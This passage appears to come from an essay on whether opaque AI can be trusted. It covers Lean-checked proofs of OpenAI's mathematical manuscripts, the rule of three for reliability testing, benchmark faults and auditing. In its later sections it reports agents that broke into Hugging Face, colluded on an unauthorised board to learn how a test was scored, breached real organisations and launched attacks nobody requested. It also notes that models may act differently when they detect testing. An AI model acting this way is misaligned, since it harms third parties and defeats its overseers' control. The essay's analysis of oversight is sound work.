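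| Decision-maker | Understanding, rated straight away | Understanding, rated after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Parole algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Recruitment algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Scan-reading algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Ratings fell for every decision-maker after participants tried to give an explanation, but they fell much more for the humans. This is probably because people assume others think as they do. In another experiment, Bonezzi and colleagues told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a prisoner will reoffend, and told the rest that it is very difficult. Only those told it was easy showed a larger illusion of understanding for the judge than for the algorithm.

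The researchers also found that this illusion of understanding made people trust human decisions more than algorithmic ones. They think it could have the opposite effect when people project their own prejudices onto a human judge. Either way, the illusion is a poor basis for trust because it largely disappears when someone asks for details.

People can be wrong even about their own reasons. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photo and asked why they had picked it. Most did not notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. These reasons are a little like the after-the-fact arguments in the experiment by Palod and colleagues.

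People differ from opaque models, though, because giving a reason can change what a person does next. When participants in a follow-up study chose between the same faces again, they tended to pick the one they had defended. Similarly, a recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will face criticism if she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day. Her stated reason may be a poor account of the first decision, but it gives others a rule to hold her to. A separate program that explains an opaque model's outputs doesn't change what the model does next.

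It is unclear how much this favours people, because there may be no tests of whether human reasons predict later decisions better than AI explanations do. Criticism can keep a recruiter consistent only if someone compares her decisions, and rejected applicants seldom see one another's files. Even so, the point casts doubt on the claim that human decisions are never more transparent than those of opaque AI.

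The second premise Hill identifies is also doubtful. If judges and algorithms are equally opaque, we could reasonably ask for more openness from both. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and argue that some situations justify a higher standard for algorithms. Scale is one possible reason. A prejudiced loan officer affects the applicants she sees, but a lender may use the same faulty model for every applicant in the country.

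AI compares more favourably with doctors on reliability than on transparency. Researchers have tested EchoNext-Mini on tens of thousands of patients, and anyone with the model can repeat the test. Few cardiologists have had their judgements tested on that scale, so a patient who prefers her doctor's opinion because she feels she understands it may be choosing the less tested one.

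## How can the public check that an AI is reliable?

Anyone with a copy of EchoNext-Mini can repeat the tests on it, but hardly any patients will. Most people see one answer at a time and want to know whether it is right. Sometimes they can check it themselves with little effort. When they can't, they depend on the system's record and on whoever kept it.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

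Suppose an AI tells you that there is a way through a maze. You can't confirm this without solving the maze yourself. If the AI also draws the path, you can follow the line and see within seconds whether it crosses a wall. You don't need to know how the AI found the path to do this.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use this example to argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They compare the maze to a family of computer science problems whose solutions seem to take very long to find but are quick to check. For example, colouring a large map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match may require a very long search, but checking a finished map only requires looking at each border once.

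Most of the explanations that researchers have tested on people instead show which features influenced the AI's output. If an AI calls a film review positive and highlights a phrase about wonderful special effects, you can see what it picked up on, but you have to read the whole review to learn whether the critic liked the film. By contrast, if an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, you can confirm the answer by reading that sentence alone.

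Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from published studies and judge that in five of these tests, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but five cases are few, and Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public.

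An answer that is easy to check can be useful even if the AI is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies images correctly 80% of the time, helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose correct answers she can always recognise. She accepts those and does the rest herself:

accuracy together = 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.80) = 0.82

She does slightly better than she would alone. Without a way to recognise the correct answers, she would be wise to ignore this AI.

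For a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation describes how the AI reached its answer. The reasoning traces that readers found persuasive would be harmless if readers could check every step. But a reader needs some knowledge to recognise a correct solution, even if she couldn't have found it herself. Some checks can show that an answer is wrong without showing whether a right one exists. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but there may be another way out. And a judge has to use a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend before anyone can verify it.

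### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has gone furthest in making answers checkable. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also supplied proofs in Lean for about 42% of the main results.

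Lean is a programming language in which people or machines can write a proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. The checking program is kept small so that experts can inspect it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that a proof that passes and uses no unproved assumptions can be wrong only if the checker is wrong. The reader doesn't have to understand the proof or the model that wrote it.

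She still has to look for unproved assumptions. Lean has a placeholder that makes it accept a claim without proof, so that people can work on the rest of a long proof first. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 proofs from one test of a model because they relied on this placeholder. The placeholder is easy to catch because a computer can search for it.

It is harder to confirm that the formal statement means the same as its English version. The statement "every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no such numbers, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Real projects contain less obvious examples. In one formalisation of a result in kinetic theory, the study of how particles move in gases, a human reviewer noticed that a statement held only because the class of functions it referred to contained only the zero function.

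Such mistakes are common even when experts write the statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems from a leading journal that people formalised and reviewed by hand. Later audits by AI models found mistakes in 11 of the formal versions, and found that seven of the original papers had left out assumptions, mostly trivial, without which the theorem was false. In FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, contributors had made 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

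Checking the statement is still much less work than checking the proof. A theorem may take half a page to state and hundreds of pages to prove. A mathematician who knows the subject can read the half page and let the computer check the proof.

### The manuscripts without a Lean proof

OpenAI warned that some of the results it had not formalised could contain errors, and it withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Reports disagree about who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit, citing OpenAI, while Infobae reports that outside experts found the error behind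 the withdrawals.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this doesn't estimate the error rate, because few people had examined the rest. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the larger part of the collection, which has no Lean proof.

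Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. If each family of results answers one of the 4,000 problems, the model produced something worth publishing for about 9% of them, though OpenAI may have left out solutions it thought minor. A success rate of 9% would be terrible for a system that gives medical advice. In mathematics it may not matter much where Lean can pick out the successes, just as the person classifying images could, but it matters a great deal for the manuscripts that Lean has not checked.

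### When the proof and the paper differ

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they do not match. For example, a bound claimed in the paper requires four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and is therefore weaker.

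In a simpler case, Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of the correct value, 1. When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean had confirmed the claim, but anyone who took this as approval of the original argument would have been mistaken.

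Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean proof is no reason to think the argument in OpenAI's paper is right, and that the paper needs the same review as any other. They do not say the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore be fairly confident, but a mathematician who hopes to reuse the paper's methods has to check them herself.

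Lean also does nothing to make a proof readable, so a result can be about as certain as anything people know while almost nobody can say why it is true. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured Lean code from 96 projects in OpenAI's collection and found that 40% of the proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Lean's main library of mathematics. In those proofs, the intermediate claims add length without saving work. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the manuscripts as AI slop.

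OpenAI's next big announcement gave the public much less evidence. On 26 October, it said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. According to Hindustan Times, the proof runs to 1,147 pages, and OpenAI is keeping it private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until they release it, no one else can check it.

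### How many tests are enough?

Few answers outside mathematics and programming can be checked easily and conclusively. For the rest, Fok and Weld recommend relying on whichever is more likely to be right, the person or the AI. They say this choice should be judged by what the person could have known at the time. A patient who saw the best doctor in the world didn't make a mistake just because the treatment failed. But following this advice requires knowing how likely the AI is to be right, which takes a surprisingly large number of tests when failures are rare.

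Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that one result tells you nothing about the next. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without any failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

We want to rule out a failure rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence. To do this, we need enough trials that a system with that failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

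(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and when *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. So *n* must be about 3 ÷ *p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a tester needs about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure.

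| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Time for a user who asks ten questions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 820 years |

One failure weakens the test's conclusion but does not make the test worthless. After one failure in 3,000 trials, the tester can claim only that the failure rate is below about 0.16%. To claim a rate below 0.1% again, she would need about 4,750 trials in total, with no further failure.

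The trials must also resemble real use and be independent. If a company writes 30 versions of each of 100 medical questions, it can count 3,000 trials. But a model that misunderstands a drug will probably get all 30 versions of the question about it wrong, so the evidence is closer to what 100 independent trials would provide.

### Failures too rare for users to notice

The last column of the table assumes that the user learns whether each answer was right, which, as we have seen, seldom happens. Even if she did, she would learn little from her experience about rare but dangerous errors. If an AI gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers, a user who has asked 3,000 questions has a 74% chance of never having seen any. If the same AI answers 100 million questions a day, it gives dangerous advice 10,000 times a day.

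Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that people's trust in a system drifts away from what it deserves because each satisfactory answer makes them a little readier to rely on the next, and serious failures are too rare to correct them. They offer a framework and no new data, but the same mechanism made pilots and factory operators complacent about machines that nearly always worked.

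Individual users can't solve this problem by being more careful. Somebody has to collect reports of failures in one place. If 10,000 people each report a bad answer to the same office, its staff may notice that 4,000 of the answers concerned the same drug, a pattern that is hard to see when each person only tells a friend.

### How a good score can mislead

A benchmark is a standard set of problems for comparing AI models, and a faulty one can mislead everybody who uses it. SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark, contains 500 programming tasks from real software projects, with automatic tests that check whether a model's solution works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of it and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The Decoder describes the findings in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing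 on*.

OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed. The tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A good programmer could therefore lose marks for a correct solution that the tests didn't expect, while a model that remembered the published solution could gain marks without being able to solve a new problem. Nobody could tell from a score of, say, 80% how much each fault had affected it.

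Even a sound test can stop applying when conditions change, as EchoNext-Mini's lower scores at a second hospital showed. A chatbot's developer can replace the model overnight and keep the same name, and 3,000 successful trials of the old version don't count towards the new one. Kasneci and Kasneci add that a model that tests well on single questions may behave badly in a long conversation, or after it has stored something false in its memory.

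Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so even a large and realistic test could overstate how well they behave elsewhere.

### Right answers from an agent that broke the rules

Most measures of reliability count how often a system gets the right result, but an agent can get that result by doing something it wasn't allowed to do. Suppose a company asks an agent to find the cheapest flight to Madrid, and it finds one by logging in with another employee's password. A test that measures only the fare would record a success.

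In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be working out how the test was scored.

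The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In both cases, the agents' capability made the breaches worse.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured this kind of failure. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated and some of OpenAI's safeguards were switched off, so these are not the rates to expect in public use. The results still show that a more capable model can be more likely to act outside its task.

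We could treat staying within instructions as one more kind of reliability and apply the rule of three to it, but it's hard to know what to count as a failure. A tester can list the right answers to 3,000 questions, but she can't list every way an agent might exceed its instructions, and the agent's final report may omit what it did along the way.

### Why some view of the inside may be needed

Investigators need records of the agent's actions to find such breaches, and some evidence of its reasons to understand them. METR's investigation covered the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. Without the messages and written reasoning, METR could have established that the agents attacked Hugging Face but could have said much less about why. Such records are the closest thing AI has to the flight recorder that Schliesser found missing.

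An AI's written reasoning may become less useful for checking its reliability. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. Written reasoning was never fully dependable evidence, but a monitor that catches half of an agent's bad plans is better than none. If this evidence gets weaker while agents take on longer tasks, it will be harder to tell how they got good results.

The strongest practical argument against treating opacity as harmless is that past results are little evidence of how an AI will behave in situations that no test included. A doctor can learn most of what she needs to know about an ECG model from its track record, because the model only produces a number. But an agent with access to a company's email can do harm in such untested situations.

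Companies can also limit what an agent can do. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that a model only propose actions, while a separate system that the model cannot influence decides whether to allow them. If a bank uses an AI to draft payments but requires an employee to release any above $1,000, it can lose at most $1,000 on a single unreviewed payment, however opaque the AI is. These limits need testing too, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated.

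### Who checks on the public's behalf?

Ordinary users can't run 3,000 trials or read 70,000 messages, so somebody has to do it for them. Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, wants independent auditors to publish how often chatbots and search tools are wrong and how quickly their makers correct them. The speed of correction is worth publishing because users can observe it without technical knowledge. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its three faulty manuscripts within a day and has promised to keep earlier versions public so anyone can see what changed.

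Outside evaluators have so far depended largely on AI companies for access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside the developer. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this. Later that month, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that includes an external auditor and a board committee. These promises are voluntary, so a company that finds its evaluators inconvenient can later restrict what they see, and the public might not hear about it.

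Laws can make access compulsory. Illinois has chosen an audit law, which puts the duty on the developer. California's approach is a registry of auditors, meant to help people find out who is doing the checking. Each measure is of little use without the other, because a compulsory audit is weak evidence if the firm is unknown, and even a well-known auditor can't examine a system that its owner keeps closed.

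The European Union has the broadest powers. Since August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and fine the companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, including those that protect people applying for jobs or loans, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

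Incident reports cover what audits miss, but they depend on someone noticing the incident. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on July 16, three days after it ended, but OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. The breaches that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July dated back to April. A rule requiring developers to report known incidents would not have made OpenAI or Anthropic discover these sooner, so victims and outside researchers also need a way to report incidents.

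### What makes a checker trustworthy?

O'Neill's test for well-placed trust is to look for honesty, competence and reliability, and it applies to auditors as much as to the companies they audit. Independence is part of honesty and can be hard to judge. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, advised OpenAI on publishing its manuscripts. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* calls the panel independent and also says OpenAI formed it.

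The panel's actions are better evidence of its independence than who set it up. It urged companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results. OpenAI published estimates of the computing power, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that it disclosed neither the prompts nor the model's name, and that the panel has not endorsed the results. The panel is behaving as an independent body should by withholding its endorsement and giving public advice that its sponsor doesn't fully follow, and there would be more reason to worry if all its advice were private.

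Competence is easier to measure, because we can test auditors the same way we test AI systems. Suppose 20 of 100 AI products have a serious fault. A careful auditor finds 18 of the faulty products and approves the other 82, including 2 that are faulty. A careless auditor finds only 5 and approves 95, including 15 that are faulty.

| | Products approved | Approved but faulty | Chance that an approved product is faulty |
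|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Careless auditor | 95 | 15 | 16% |
| Careful auditor | 82 | 2 | 2% |

A certificate from a careless auditor is hardly better than no audit, but on a company's website it looks the same as one from a careful auditor. A company with something to hide will prefer the careless auditor, and even an honest company may choose it because it is cheaper and quicker. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, careless auditors may win most of the business.

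A regulator could test auditors by giving them systems to check, some with planted faults, without saying which ones are faulty, and publishing how many faults each auditor finds. The public would then have a track record for each auditor, which is easier to understand than the inside of an AI model or a 1,147-page proof. The regulator could also assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them.

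Somebody would still have to check the regulator, and somebody else would have to check that checker, with no natural end. Durán and Formanek found the same regress with scientific evidence. This is less of a problem when several checkers can examine the same thing and contradict one another in public. OpenAI released the code for its Navier–Stokes proof, so three researchers outside the company could compare it with the paper and publish what they found. Nobody outside the committee can yet do the same for the Yang–Mills proof.
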